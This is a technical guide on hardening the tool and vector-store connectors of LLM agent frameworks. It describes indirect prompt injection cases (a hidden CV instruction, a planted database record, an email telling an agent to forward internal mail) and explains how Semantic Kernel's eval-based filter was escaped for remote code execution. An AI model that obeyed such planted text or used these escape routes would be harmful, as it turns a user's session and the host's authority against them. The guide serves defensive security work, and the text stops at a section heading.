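# Securing the tool and vector-store connectors of LLM agent frameworks against model-generated expressions

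## How a model's output becomes an instruction to other software

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, such as search a company's records or send an email, it needs a connection to other programs. Many developers build that connection with an agent framework such as LangChain, Semantic Kernel or Spring AI, a software library that links a model to tools, data stores and memory. The model produces a tool call, structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. The framework then runs the function. A connector is the framework code that turns a tool call into an operation on another system, such as a database.

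Some of the systems that connectors reach are interpreters, programs that read text in a formal language and carry out what it specifies. A database engine interprets queries, the Python runtime interprets Python, and a search filter or spreadsheet formula often needs a small interpreter. A model-generated expression is any text or structure that a model produces and another program parses and acts on. Anyone who can influence the model's input can also influence the expression, and in severe cases can gain remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

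Researchers have written far more about attacks on a model's input than about the actions its output triggers. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of agents that plan, call tools and keep memory. About 66% of the papers dealt mainly with attacks on the model's input, while only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with tool misuse, code injection and escapes from restricted environments. The review classifies each paper by its primary vulnerability, so some of the papers on input may well discuss tools in passing. Even so, connector maintainers will find little agent research that applies to their work, and will have to borrow a good deal from older software security.

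### One search, stage by stage

In May 2026, researchers at Microsoft, which publishes Semantic Kernel, described a small "hotel finder" agent they had built to study the framework. The hotel records are kept in a vector store, a database that finds records by the similarity of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each hotel record also has ordinary fields, such as its city, and a metadata filter is a condition on those fields that narrows the search.

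Suppose a user types "Find hotels in Paris". The framework sends the model that sentence along with a tool description, which contains the name `search_hotels`, usually a line on what the function does, and a schema with a single string argument, `city`. The developer writes the description, and nobody else can change it unless the application loads its tools from a third party.

From the description and the user's sentence, the model produces a tool call:

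`search_hotels(city="Paris")`

The developer set the function and argument names, but the argument's value came from the user through the model. Nothing so far limits that value to city names.

The connector receives the value and builds a filter requiring the `city` field to equal "Paris". If it compares the two strings directly, the value is treated only as data. If it instead inserts the value into a line of text and passes that line to an interpreter, the developer controls most of the expression, but the user and the model control a piece in the middle. Semantic Kernel's in-memory store ran the filter as Python code by default until version 1.39.4 fixed the vulnerability. A point where input takes effect, such as a code evaluator, database call or file write, is called a sink.

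The connector then ranks the hotels that passed the filter by similarity to the search text. It obtains an embedding of the text, *q*, and compares it with each hotel's embedding, *d*. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, *q* · *d* / (|*q*| |*d*|), which approaches 1 as their directions align. No program parses these numbers as commands, but whoever wrote the hotel descriptions can influence which records rank highest, and therefore what the model reads next.

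Finally, the framework puts the full top records into the model's input, including any description a hotel's owner supplied, and the model writes an answer. The model may respond to the records with another tool call before it answers the user, so an owner's words can shape the argument of the second search. The answer itself can also reach a sink, for instance if a web page displays it as live HTML.

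This route has two trust boundaries, which are points where data passes from a less trusted source to a component with more authority, so the receiving side has to check it. One is where the records return to the model. The other is between the tool call and the filter. A developer can easily miss this second boundary because the code on both sides belongs to the same application and the value looks like something the application produced itself.

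### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the application, which is direct injection, or plant it in material the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a database record, which is indirect injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with first showing that typed instructions could override the developer's, and Greshake and colleagues with extending the attack to retrieved material.

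Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the application. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as part of its task. In another case, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take from earlier work by Pedro and colleagues, an attacker adds a record to a jobs database with text instructing the model to report that there are no vacancies. The record takes effect only when another user asks the chatbot for jobs.

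In the hotel finder, the equivalent is a listing that describes the rooms and breakfast, then includes a sentence telling the model to search for hotels in Lyon instead. The user who asked about Paris may never see that sentence, but the search for Lyon runs in that user's session and with that user's permissions. This kind of attack also scales well. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report on the model's testing) gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

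### What a schema leaves unchecked

A framework will normally reject a tool call that does not fit the schema, such as one with a missing argument or a number where the function expects text. Passing this check does not mean that anyone has vetted the call.

For the `city` argument, though, "Paris", "any city will do, list everything" and a fragment of program code are all valid strings. A stricter schema that accepts only the names of cities where the company has hotels would reject the last two, but it cannot establish where a value came from. The call `search_hotels(city="Lyon")` has the same form whether the city came from the user's request or from a planted sentence. The form also doesn't show what the call is for. In Anthropic's email example, the attacker's address is a valid email address, so a forwarding tool would accept it.

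Better models do not close this gap, because a hostile call can be well formed. Microsoft's researchers place the fault in the frameworks and tools that trust the parsed arguments, since the model is working as designed when it turns language into structured calls. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, approaching the problem from web security, reach a similar view. In their account, the model carries an attacker's influence to familiar sinks, such as SQL engines, page templates, command lines and outgoing web requests, which have always been dangerous when given unchecked input. The model itself usually adds no new flaw. In some applications with tools, they add, it acts as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

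If they are right, most of the remedies already exist, and connector developers can apply them without waiting for models to improve. Their claim covers the sinks, but not cases where a model chooses a harmful action it is permitted to take, such as forwarding the email, and every downstream component works correctly.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is the language in which most business databases take their queries, and SQL injection is the best-known case of data turning into code. An ordinary place name is enough to show the mechanism. A careless program might build its query by pasting in whatever city the user gives. With the Italian city of L'Aquila the result is:

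`SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = 'L'Aquila'`

In SQL a quotation mark ends a value, so the database takes only the "L" in "L'Aquila" as the value and parses "Aquila" as part of the command. This causes an error. An attacker would choose text that completes a valid command, and the database would run it.

The standard fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the query text, `SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = ?`, separately from the value, `L'Aquila`. The value's place in the query is already fixed, so no character in any value can change the query's structure. This restores the separation between code and data that is lost when the value is pasted into the query text.

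A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's message and the retrieved records as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark which passages are data, train a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or scan the input for suspicious text. David C objects that these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They make an attack less likely to work, whereas a parameterised query makes one kind of attack impossible. David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing for the risk that remains.

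David C judges from how present models work that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Whether that proves right matters little for a connector, because the comparison with SQL fails on the model's input side but holds on the output side. Once the model has produced a city name, passing it from the connector to the database is ordinary programming. A parameterised query protects that step exactly as well as if a person had typed the name into a form, though it can't determine whether the user wanted that city.

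SQL injection is also a warning that defences can lag well behind a known attack. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but according to David C, the attacks peaked only around 2010, when a great many websites already used databases and few of them had defences. Defaults improved after a decade of breaches.

### How often injection succeeds

Attack success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker. Anthropic's system card reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios. The attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. The rate was 0.0% in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest match to a connector.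 Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

Those attacks were a fixed set, but Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then tested it on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of them. It still succeeded in 36 when probes checked tool results for injected instructions before the model acted on them. Anthropic calls this set-up highly permissive, which is fair because real attackers rarely know their target that well or get 200 unnoticed attempts.

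In the runs without probes, a safety classifier diverted about 64% of the requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from the older model's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result reflects well on Fable 5.1, but it reassures a connector's author less, because the connector receives tool calls from whichever model answered.

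Independent figures for newer models are worse. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models it first covered. They succeeded in 10.0% of cases against Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises the benchmark by its high success rates, so these numbers are probably towards the upper end. Success rates also depend on how the attack reaches the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when attacks came directly through chat, and 3.77% when they were in content that an agent was processing.

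Even at the lowest of these rates, a connector needs another defence. If the 0.1% rate held for the email sent to a thousand inboxes, the attacker could expect about one success, at almost no cost.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the defender could lose. For a connector, these depend on what the attacker can write, what the model can call, and what the host process can reach. The host process is the running program that contains the framework and its connectors, along with the files, passwords and network access the operating system allows it.

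In the hotel finder, the attacker can write a chat message and perhaps a hotel description, and the model can call one function with one string. The harm that the same injection can do depends entirely on a few lines of connector code. If the connector only compares the string with the `city` field, an injection through the search can at worst return the wrong hotels. If the connector runs the string as part of a program, the injection can reach anything the host process can. With the default filter, Microsoft's researchers needed only a single prompt to open the calculator on the machine that hosted their agent.

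Developers have reason to check which tools the model can call in the running system, because the list may be longer than they believe. The .NET version of Semantic Kernel once offered the model a file-download function that its maintainers had accidentally marked as a tool. David C estimates the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools and asking what the worst result would be. Designs that restrict the whole agent, for example by withdrawing powerful tools while it reads a stranger's email, make that worst result less severe.

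Choosing a different model changes how likely an attack is to succeed, but not how much damage a successful attack can do. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a web application called TicketOracle, in which a model can make the server send web requests, and ran five attack scenarios against it with seven models. Susceptibility differed substantially between models, although the insecure application was the same. A connector may well stay in use longer than several models, and its author often can't control which model a customer uses with it. Microsoft's rule for that situation is to treat every tool argument that the model can influence as input from an attacker.

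## Tracing model output and deciding what the model may supply

A reviewer needs to know which arguments the model can influence and where each one ends up before treating them as hostile. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 vulnerabilities from 50 popular agent projects on GitHub, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. Tools accounted for 68 of the vulnerabilities, and in 52 of these the project had passed the model's output directly to a tool as an argument without proper filtering. This was the most common root cause.

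### The review, step by step

The review starts with a list of every function the model can call. The best source is the running system, where the developer logs one complete request to the model and copies out the tool descriptions. Documentation may omit some functions, because a plug-in can register functions that nobody on the team asked for, and one misplaced marker can expose an internal method, as with Semantic Kernel's file-download function. The community organisation OWASP publishes guidance on software security. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a chatbot whose extension also contains administrative functions meant for a more privileged model. The chatbot's model passes its response to the extension unchecked, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

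The list can also grow after the review, because some agents load third-party tools while they run (Sotiropoulos, *Agentic Security*, 2026). Comparing a saved copy with the live list each time the agent starts will catch additions.

Next, the reviewer follows each argument through the code to its sink, including where the code renames the value, joins it to a longer string or passes it to a library. The reviewer also has to read the library's code, because a method named `filter` may compare two values or may compile its argument and run it, and the call looks the same either way. The trace must also cover code that runs before the tool, such as the framework's parser, which extracts the function name and arguments from the model's reply. Shen and colleagues traced seven vulnerabilities to parsers of this kind.

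At the sink, the reviewer names the interpreter as exactly as possible, for instance "PostgreSQL" or "the Linux shell", because each has its own special characters and dangerous functions. The value may pass through two interpreters in a row, as when a library translates a search filter into SQL. If the code only compares or adds the value, there is no interpreter and the trace is finished.

The last thing to record is the authority the interpreter runs with: the operating system account, the database role, any stored passwords, and the networks it can reach. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied agents such as OpenClaw that people install on their own computers. Every component of such an agent runs with the full privileges of the user who launched it, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one component. A connector on a server can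 have the same problem if it needs to read only one table but runs in a process that holds the password for the whole database.

At each trust boundary, Zhang and colleagues ask what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component mediates between the two. The reviewer then inspects that component's code. There is a flaw if no component checks the data, or if the check runs after the operation has taken effect. Automated tools such as the one Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) describe in *AGENT AUDIT* search for the same paths from tool arguments to dangerous calls.

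A trace continues after model output is stored, because a program that reads the value later may use it unsafely. Suppose an agent safely saves a customer's home town, L'Aquila, with a parameterised query. Later, a reporting script reads the town back and pastes it into a new query, because the script's author assumed that the company's own database held only clean data. The apostrophe in the name then breaks the query. Security engineers call this second-order SQL injection. To find such cases, the reviewer lists every program that reads the stored field, including scheduled jobs, staff web pages and the agent's own memory, and continues the trace from each one.

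### Sinks and their worst outcomes

Eight kinds of sink cover most of what connectors do. The CWE numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of types of software weakness. The scores are average CVSS ratings, which measure a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

| Sink | Worst outcome | CWE | Flaws that Shen and colleagues counted (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code evaluator | The attacker runs any code inside the host process | CWE-94 | 48 (9.24) |
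| Filter language | The search returns records it should exclude, or the attacker runs code if the library executes filters as a program | CWE-943 or CWE-94 | No separate count |
| SQL or graph query | The attacker reads, changes or deletes whatever the database account can reach, and with some engines controls the host | CWE-89 or CWE-943 | 15 (8.70), SQL only |
| Template | The attacker runs code on the server if the model supplies the template itself, or a script in a reader's browser if it supplies an unescaped value | CWE-1336 or CWE-79 | 20 (6.73), browser scripts only |
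| File path | The attacker reads secrets or overwrites a program file | CWE-22 | 39 (8.15) |
| Web address | The server contacts internal systems or sends data to the attacker | CWE-918 | 20 (7.41) |
| Shell command | The attacker runs any command the host account is allowed to run | CWE-78 | 7 (8.32) |
| Object loader | The attacker runs code while the loader rebuilds the object | CWE-502 | 3 (6.77) |

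These counts include flaws that attackers reach through ordinary web forms, so they are a better measure of the sinks than of the risk from models. The low score for object loaders is based on three cases and does not justify reviewing these loaders last, because their worst outcome is as bad as a code evaluator's.

### The OWASP and CWE classifications

OWASP's ranking of risks for LLM applications lists this problem as improper output handling, which it defines as insufficient validation of a model's output before other components receive it. Its main advice is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions. The entry fell from fifth place to tenth in the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a community vote and one-quarter to a set of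 7,714 recorded incidents. Invicti, which sells security software, attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other risks.

The lower rank is weak evidence about the risk to connectors, because the list covers all kinds of LLM applications, including chatbots with no tools. Shen and colleagues looked only at agents and found that unfiltered tool arguments were the leading cause of vulnerabilities.

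OWASP (2025) launched a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its entry on unexpected code execution, ASI05, covers unsafe code generation, shell commands and deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from stored or transmitted data) when hostile prompts or data trigger them. A search filter that lets an attacker run code belongs under both improper output handling and ASI05. An email tool that works correctly but forwards messages to an attacker's address belongs instead under ASI02, the agent list's entry on tool misuse.

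In its *CWE-1426* entry, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", MITRE discourages analysts from assigning that number to real vulnerabilities and asks them to look for the underlying weakness. It suggests CWE-94 where a program feeds model output to a component that parses and executes code, and CWE-116 where the program should have escaped the output. Like Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, MITRE finds that many "prompt injection" vulnerabilities appear to be ordinary injection flaws, and it compares them to second-order SQL injection.

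Few analysts use CWE-1426 in practice. The *CWE-1426* page in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities. One is in the team-chat program Mattermost, which did not restrict the domains that its AI plug-in's model could request, so an attacker could extract data from servers the victim had access to. This is the same unrestricted web address weakness that CWE-918 describes. Maintainers will find far more precedents by searching for the type of sink than by searching for AI.

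### Four degrees of control

The right protection depends on how much of an expression the model supplies. It may supply a value, a field name, the structure of a condition, or a whole query or program.

In a search for hotels in Paris, "Paris" is a value. Passing it through a parameterised query or comparing it directly in the connector's code prevents it from being executed as code. The value may still be wrong or too long, so the connector should also check its type, range and length.

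Parameters don't work when the model chooses a field name, such as the column to sort by. A database needs the column names before it can plan a query, so a placeholder can stand only for a value. If a connector sends the word `price` as the parameter in `ORDER BY ?`, a database will typically treat it as the same text for every row, and the sort has no effect. A developer who notices this may paste the name into the query instead, which brings back the injection flaw.

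The remedy for field names is an allowlist, a list of the only fields the model may choose. The connector looks up the model's choice in this list and writes its own copy of the column name into the query, so the model's text for the field name never reaches the database.

Listing every permitted answer becomes impractical once the model decides the structure of a condition. Four fields and ten comparison operators give 40 kinds of comparison. Three comparisons joined by "and" or "or" can take 40³ × 2² × 2 = 512,000 forms before any values are filled in, where the last factor counts the two ways to place the brackets.

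The connector can, however, keep an allowlist of permitted parts. It parses the condition into a syntax tree, which has one node for each operation, name or value, and rejects the tree if any node's type is not on the allowlist. Limits on the tree's depth and size prevent a huge condition from tying up the server. The connector then builds the real filter from the approved tree and discards the model's text.

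A condition can be checked part by part because a comparison can only be true or false of a record. Whole queries and programs can also call functions and change data, so approving each part doesn't show what the whole will do. Reading a file and sending a web request may each be legitimate, but together they can leak the file. Computer scientists proved in the 1950s that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

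When the model writes a whole query or program, the dependable protection is therefore to restrict what that code can access and do. A query can run under a database account that can read only certain tables, and a program can run in a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and functions it can reach. NVIDIA concluded from a remote code execution flaw in an analytics pipeline that sandboxing is essential for model-written code. These limits reduce the harm a hostile query can do, but they don't ensure that a query answers the user's question.

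In many vulnerable connectors, the model controls more than the developer intended. Shen and colleagues give an example from LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. Its `DuckDBRetriever` was supposed to treat search text only as a value, but it pasted the text into an SQL statement, so the text could alter the statement. Since DuckDB can also write files and load extensions, an attacker could then take control of the host. Sending the text as a parameter would have prevented this.

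LlamaIndex's `NLSQLRetriever` is a harder case because the model writes the whole SQL statement by design. In the researchers' example, a user asks to delete a table, the model writes the statement, and the retriever runs it. Query parameters can't help, because there is no developer-written query to separate the model's text from.

### Parameters, filter objects or query text

When designing a tool, the developer decides how much control the model gets, and this choice also limits what users can ask. A request like "Hotels in Paris under €150" needs only fixed typed parameters, such as a `city` and a `max_price`. In an example from LangChain's JavaScript documentation, the model supplies a search text, a start year and an author, and the application's code turns these into conditions, so the team only has to secure the values. But users can't ask for documents from before 2005 until someone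 adds an end year.

The request "Hotels in Paris under €150, or in Lyon with a pool" joins conditions on different fields with an "or". It needs a structured filter object, which is nested data where each node holds an operator, a field or a value. The team then has to secure the object's field names, operators and size, as well as its translation into the data store's syntax.

A model that may write free text in a query language such as SQL can express questions the developer did not foresee, including ones that need grouping and arithmetic, such as "Which city's prices have risen most since spring?" But the team must then guard against misuse of everything the database account can do.

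Natural-language input can be even harder to defend because it has no formal grammar to check. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts commands such as "clean old items", and an attacker persuades the agent that valid records are old, so the agent deletes them. An `older_than` parameter that takes a date would at least let the connector refuse recent dates.

Developers should generally pick the most restrictive design that answers the questions users ask, which they can identify more reliably from logs than by guessing. One agent can combine designs. If most questions concern city, price and date, the main search tool can take just those parameters, while a separate reporting tool with a read-only account handles other questions.

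### LangChain's self-querying retriever

LangChain's self-querying retriever is a working example of the filter-object design. In LangChain's *How to do "self-querying" retrieval*, the developer of a film search declares four fields (genre, year, director and rating), each with a type and a description. The framework puts these into a prompt that asks the model for a search text and a filter. Given a request for science fiction films from the 1990s, directed by Luc Besson and about taxi drivers, the chain produces the search text "taxi driver" and a filter equivalent to this:

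`and(eq("genre", "science fiction"), and(gte("year", 1990), lt("year", 2000)), eq("director", "Luc Besson"))`

A parser with a fixed grammar converts the filter into a tree of Python objects. A translator specific to the vector store then converts the tree into that store's syntax, so the model never has to write it.

The prompt instructs the model to use only the listed operators and existing fields, but injected text can override these instructions, so protection has to be in the code. LangChain's code defines closed lists of ten comparators and three logical operators, and an operator outside these lists cannot become part of the tree. But it accepts any string as a field name and any type of data as a value.

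The parser can enforce an allowlist of field names, but LangChain's *from_components* reference page shows that this is optional and off by default. One of the framework's ready-made functions turns the allowlist on and fills it with the declared fields, according to a copy of the code at Supermodel Tools. The film guide's sample code for assembling the retriever by hand creates the parser without an allowlist. A developer who copies that sample gets a prompt that lists four fields and a parser that accepts any field name. If the records also have an undeclared `owner` field, any remaining check on its use must come from the translator or the store.

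LangChain's JavaScript version lets the developer add a fixed filter and join it to the model's filter with "and". If *D* is the set of records the developer's filter allows and *M* is the set the model's filter matches, the search covers only the records in both sets, *D* ∩ *M*, so it can't include a record outside *D* whatever the model writes. If the developer joined the filters with "or" instead, the search would cover *D* ∪ *M*, and a broad enough *M* would include every record. The guarantee holds only if the two filters remain separate objects. If the connector combines them into one string, the model's text may be able to change how they are joined.

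### What constrained output formats guarantee

Many model providers can force a reply to fit a schema. At each step the model assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to every possible next token *t*. Constrained decoding sets this probability to zero for tokens that could not lead to a valid reply and rescales the rest. If *V* is the set of tokens still allowed, each token *t* in *V* gets the probability *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in *V*. A finished reply will have the right fields and types, and any field with a list of options in the schema will contain one of them. A reply that reaches its length limit may still be cut off before it is complete.

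Rescaling can also produce a valid but wrong answer. If the schema allows only Paris and Lyon and the user asks about Rome, the model has to choose one of the two. Adding a "none of these" option lets the connector detect such a request.

The guarantee covers only what the schema describes. LangChain's prompt specifies an object in which the filter is a string, and a schema that specifies a string allows any text inside it. To constrain the condition as well, the developer has to describe it as a nested object with listed operators and field names, though values such as a director's name would still be free text.

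A connector should also check the arguments itself, even when the provider has constrained them. Later calls may come from a different model, a test script or a saved conversation, and their arguments may not have been constrained in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a travel company has extended the hotel finder. The finder's documentation lists five tools, but a logged request to the model contains six, because a plug-in has registered `fetch_page`. The six tools take fifteen arguments in total.

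| Tool | Arguments | What the trace finds |
|---|---|---|
| `search_hotels` | `text`, `city`, `max_price`, `sort_by`, `condition` | `text` becomes an embedding; `city` and `max_price` are query parameters; the connector pastes `sort_by` into SQL and runs `condition` as Python on the results |
| `get_booking` | `booking_id` | Query parameter |
| `quote_price` | `hotel_id`, `nights`, `formula` | `hotel_id` and `nights` are query parameters; `formula` goes to a code evaluator |
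| `send_confirmation` | `booking_id`, `language`, `message` | `booking_id` is a query parameter; `language` comes from a fixed list; a template escapes `message` |
| `save_itinerary` | `file_name`, `content` | `file_name` becomes part of a path; the tool stores `content` as plain text |
| `fetch_page` | `url` | The server requests whatever address it receives |

Ten of the fifteen arguments can stay as they are, although the trace shows that some need changes elsewhere in the code. Binding `booking_id` as a parameter keeps it from changing the query, but the model can still supply another customer's booking number. Both tools that take a booking number must check that the booking belongs to the signed-in user, and they must get that user's identity from the session, never from the model. The `content` of an itinerary is harmless in a text file, but a staff web page later displays it as HTML,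 so that page has to escape it.

The other five are `sort_by`, `condition`, `formula`, `file_name` and `url`. No feature of the product uses `fetch_page`, so the team removes the tool, which also removes `url`. Of the remaining four, `condition` and `formula` are the most urgent because both run as code in a process that holds the database and email passwords.

The model only needed `formula` to apply discounts, so the team replaces it with a `discount_code` and moves the arithmetic into the application. The application can also generate file names, so the team removes `file_name`. `sort_by` now accepts only price, rating or distance, and the connector maps each choice to a column.

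The remaining argument is `condition`. The logs include customer questions that combine requirements with "or", which fixed parameters would rule out. The team therefore replaces the Python text with a filter object that can use six named fields, and the connector checks every node before it builds the filter. `condition` is now the only argument in which the model supplies more than a value or a choice from a list.

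## Search filters that are run as program code

The travel company's old `condition` argument let the model write Python, so a reviewer could see the danger in the tool's design. In the Python edition of Semantic Kernel, the model supplied only a city name, but that was enough for remote code execution (CVE-2026-26030).

### From a city name to a Python function

The design dates from June 2025. Until then, a developer using the Python edition described a filter by calling methods on a filter object, for example `equal_to("category", "AI")`. In version 1.34, Microsoft (2025) replaced these objects with lambda expressions, which are short Python functions without a name, and promoted them as type-safe and highly expressive. The filter for hotels in Paris became:

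`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

Here `x` stands for one hotel record, and the function returns true if that hotel's city is Paris. Developers normally write a lambda in the program's source, but the search tool needs a new filter for every tool call, after the program has been written. The framework therefore built the function as text, pasted the model's value between the quotation marks, and passed the result to `eval()`, the Python function that runs text as code.

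As in SQL, the apostrophe in L'Aquila ends the string too early and causes an error:

`lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'`

An attacker would instead choose a value that closes the string and continues with valid Python, which `eval()` would run with the host process's permissions.

Microsoft's researchers say that for an agent to be exposed, an attacker must be able to influence its input by prompt injection, and the agent must use the search plug-in with the in-memory vector store in its default configuration. An entry in the company's vulnerability guide (Microsoft, 2026) describes a second route that needs no model. Some applications let users submit filter strings over the network, and those strings reach the same evaluator directly. Microsoft rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 on the assumption that the attacker has an ordinary account, but states elsewhere in the entry that the attacker need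 not sign in. In practice, whether the attacker needs an account depends on whether the application requires users to log in.

### Why the check on the filter failed

Semantic Kernel's developers expected that someone might put code into a filter and built three defences. The framework parsed the finished line into a syntax tree and required it to be a single lambda expression, which excluded statements such as imports and class definitions. It then searched the tree for names on a blocklist, including `eval` and `open`, and rejected the filter if it found one. Finally, it ran the function in an environment without Python's built-in functions, so a call to `open` to read a file would fail because the name was undefined.

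Requiring the filter to be a lambda expression did little to stop code injection, because a lambda can contain any expression, including calls to other functions. The injected code was part of a valid lambda.

Removing the built-in functions took away their names but left the functions in memory. Every value in Python, even a number or an empty list, is an object with links to other objects, such as its type, which link to others in turn. Code can start from a harmless value and follow these links to an object that loads modules or starts programs. The researchers' attack did this, so it didn't need the missing names.

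The blocklist was therefore the only real barrier. It had to block every route from any value a filter could reference to any dangerous function, while an attacker needed only one route that it missed. Nobody has a complete list of those routes. They change whenever the application imports another library, and a new release of Python can add more. The researchers' route used several names missing from the blocklist. The check also inspected only two kinds of node in the syntax tree, although Python has other ways to refer to the same things.

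Blocklists have this weakness in other languages too. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Adversa AI that found attackers could get past command filters because text-matching guards and the command shell interpret the same command differently.

### The four layers of the repair

Microsoft's researchers describe the repair in version 1.39.4 as four layers of protection.

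An allowlist of node types permits only constructs such as comparisons, "and" and "or", arithmetic and literal values. It rejects everything else, including syntax introduced in later versions of Python, so the framework's developers no longer have to anticipate each dangerous construct.

Function calls have their own allowlist. A call that changes a word to lower case and a call that deletes a file are the same type of node, so a rule about node types would allow both or block both. The second list limits filters to functions that the developers have judged safe.

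The repair also allows a filter to use only one bare name, the lambda's own parameter (`x` in the hotel example). The filter therefore cannot refer directly to any module or function that the evaluator can access.

The remaining layer is a blocklist of attributes that lead from an object to its type and on through the program's classes. The framework can't forbid all attributes, because filters need to refer to fields such as `x.city`, which Python parses as attributes. On its own, the blocklist would be the weakest layer, for the same reason that the original check was weak. A Semantic Kernel collection declares its fields in advance, so the framework could have allowed only those names instead. If the blocklist has a gap, the other layers should limit the harm, because an attacker who reached a powerful object would still have to call one of its functions.

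These four layers inspect the line of Python after the framework has assembled it. The pasting itself needed a separate correction. Microsoft (2025) had published the search code with the June redesign, and a copy from April 2026 still builds each filter as a line of Python. But it now writes the value with `repr()`, a Python function that turns a string into a correctly quoted literal. L'Aquila comes out in double quotation marks:

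`lambda x: x.city == "L'Aquila"`

The apostrophe is now just a character in the name. The code still inserts the field name, `city`, without this treatment. That is safe while only the developer names the tool's parameters, but it would be unsafe if the application took those names from a third party.

### The record since the repair

Public records suggest the repair came in stages. NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, lists a change in version 1.39.2 that "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, which was probably the switch from a blocklist to an allowlist. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* examines the code change behind version 1.39.4 and describes only the blocklist of attributes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) counts every version before 1.39.4 as affected, including 1.39.2. If this reading is correct, an allowlist of node types was not enough alone, because it permitted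 attribute nodes and a filter could still use any attribute.

Microsoft's list of code changes (2026) includes a further "refinement" of the in-memory filter on 12 March, which shipped in version 1.41.0 according to NewReleases. Neither record shows whether the change closed a gap or allowed more legitimate filters. A team that can choose its version has good reason to prefer 1.41.0 or later over the minimum.

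No bypass of the repair has appeared in the public databases. In April, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Semantic-Kernel package* (2026) listed no other flaw in the Python package. In August, Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* listed only one other Semantic Kernel vulnerability, the .NET file-download flaw. This is modest reassurance, because the databases contain only flaws that someone has looked for and reported.

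In March, Microsoft recorded no known attacks and rated exploitation as unlikely. Two months later, its researchers explained the attack in detail and released the vulnerable hotel finder as a hacking exercise, so the March rating offers little reassurance to anyone still running an old version. For teams that can't upgrade, the official workaround is to avoid the in-memory store in production. However, Microsoft's documentation describes the store as useful both for prototyping and for high-speed in-memory operations, and a developer could reasonably take the second use as permission to deploy it.

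### Langroid's calculations

Langroid is another Python framework for LLM applications. One of its agents lets the model fill in a field called `dataframe_calc` with a calculation on a table of retrieved records, such as the average price of the hotels in Paris. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the agent ran that calculation with the `eval()` function of pandas, a Python library for tables. An attacker who influenced the calculation could run commands on the host.

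Correct quoting would not have helped, because the model wrote the whole expression by design, as it does with LlamaIndex's `NLSQLRetriever`. Version 0.53.15 of Langroid, from May 2025, cleans the input by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors", so less common attacks may still work. It also adds warnings to the documentation. The flaw has a score of 8.1 in the record, but that score uses a newer edition of the scoring system than Microsoft used for its 9.9, so the lower number doesn't show that Langroid's flaw was milder.

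A framework like Langroid could offer a short list of named calculations, such as count, average, minimum and maximum, each applied to a declared field. These would answer many of the questions people ask about a table. If users need free-form calculations, the code has to run in isolation, like any other program a model writes.

### Spring AI's field names

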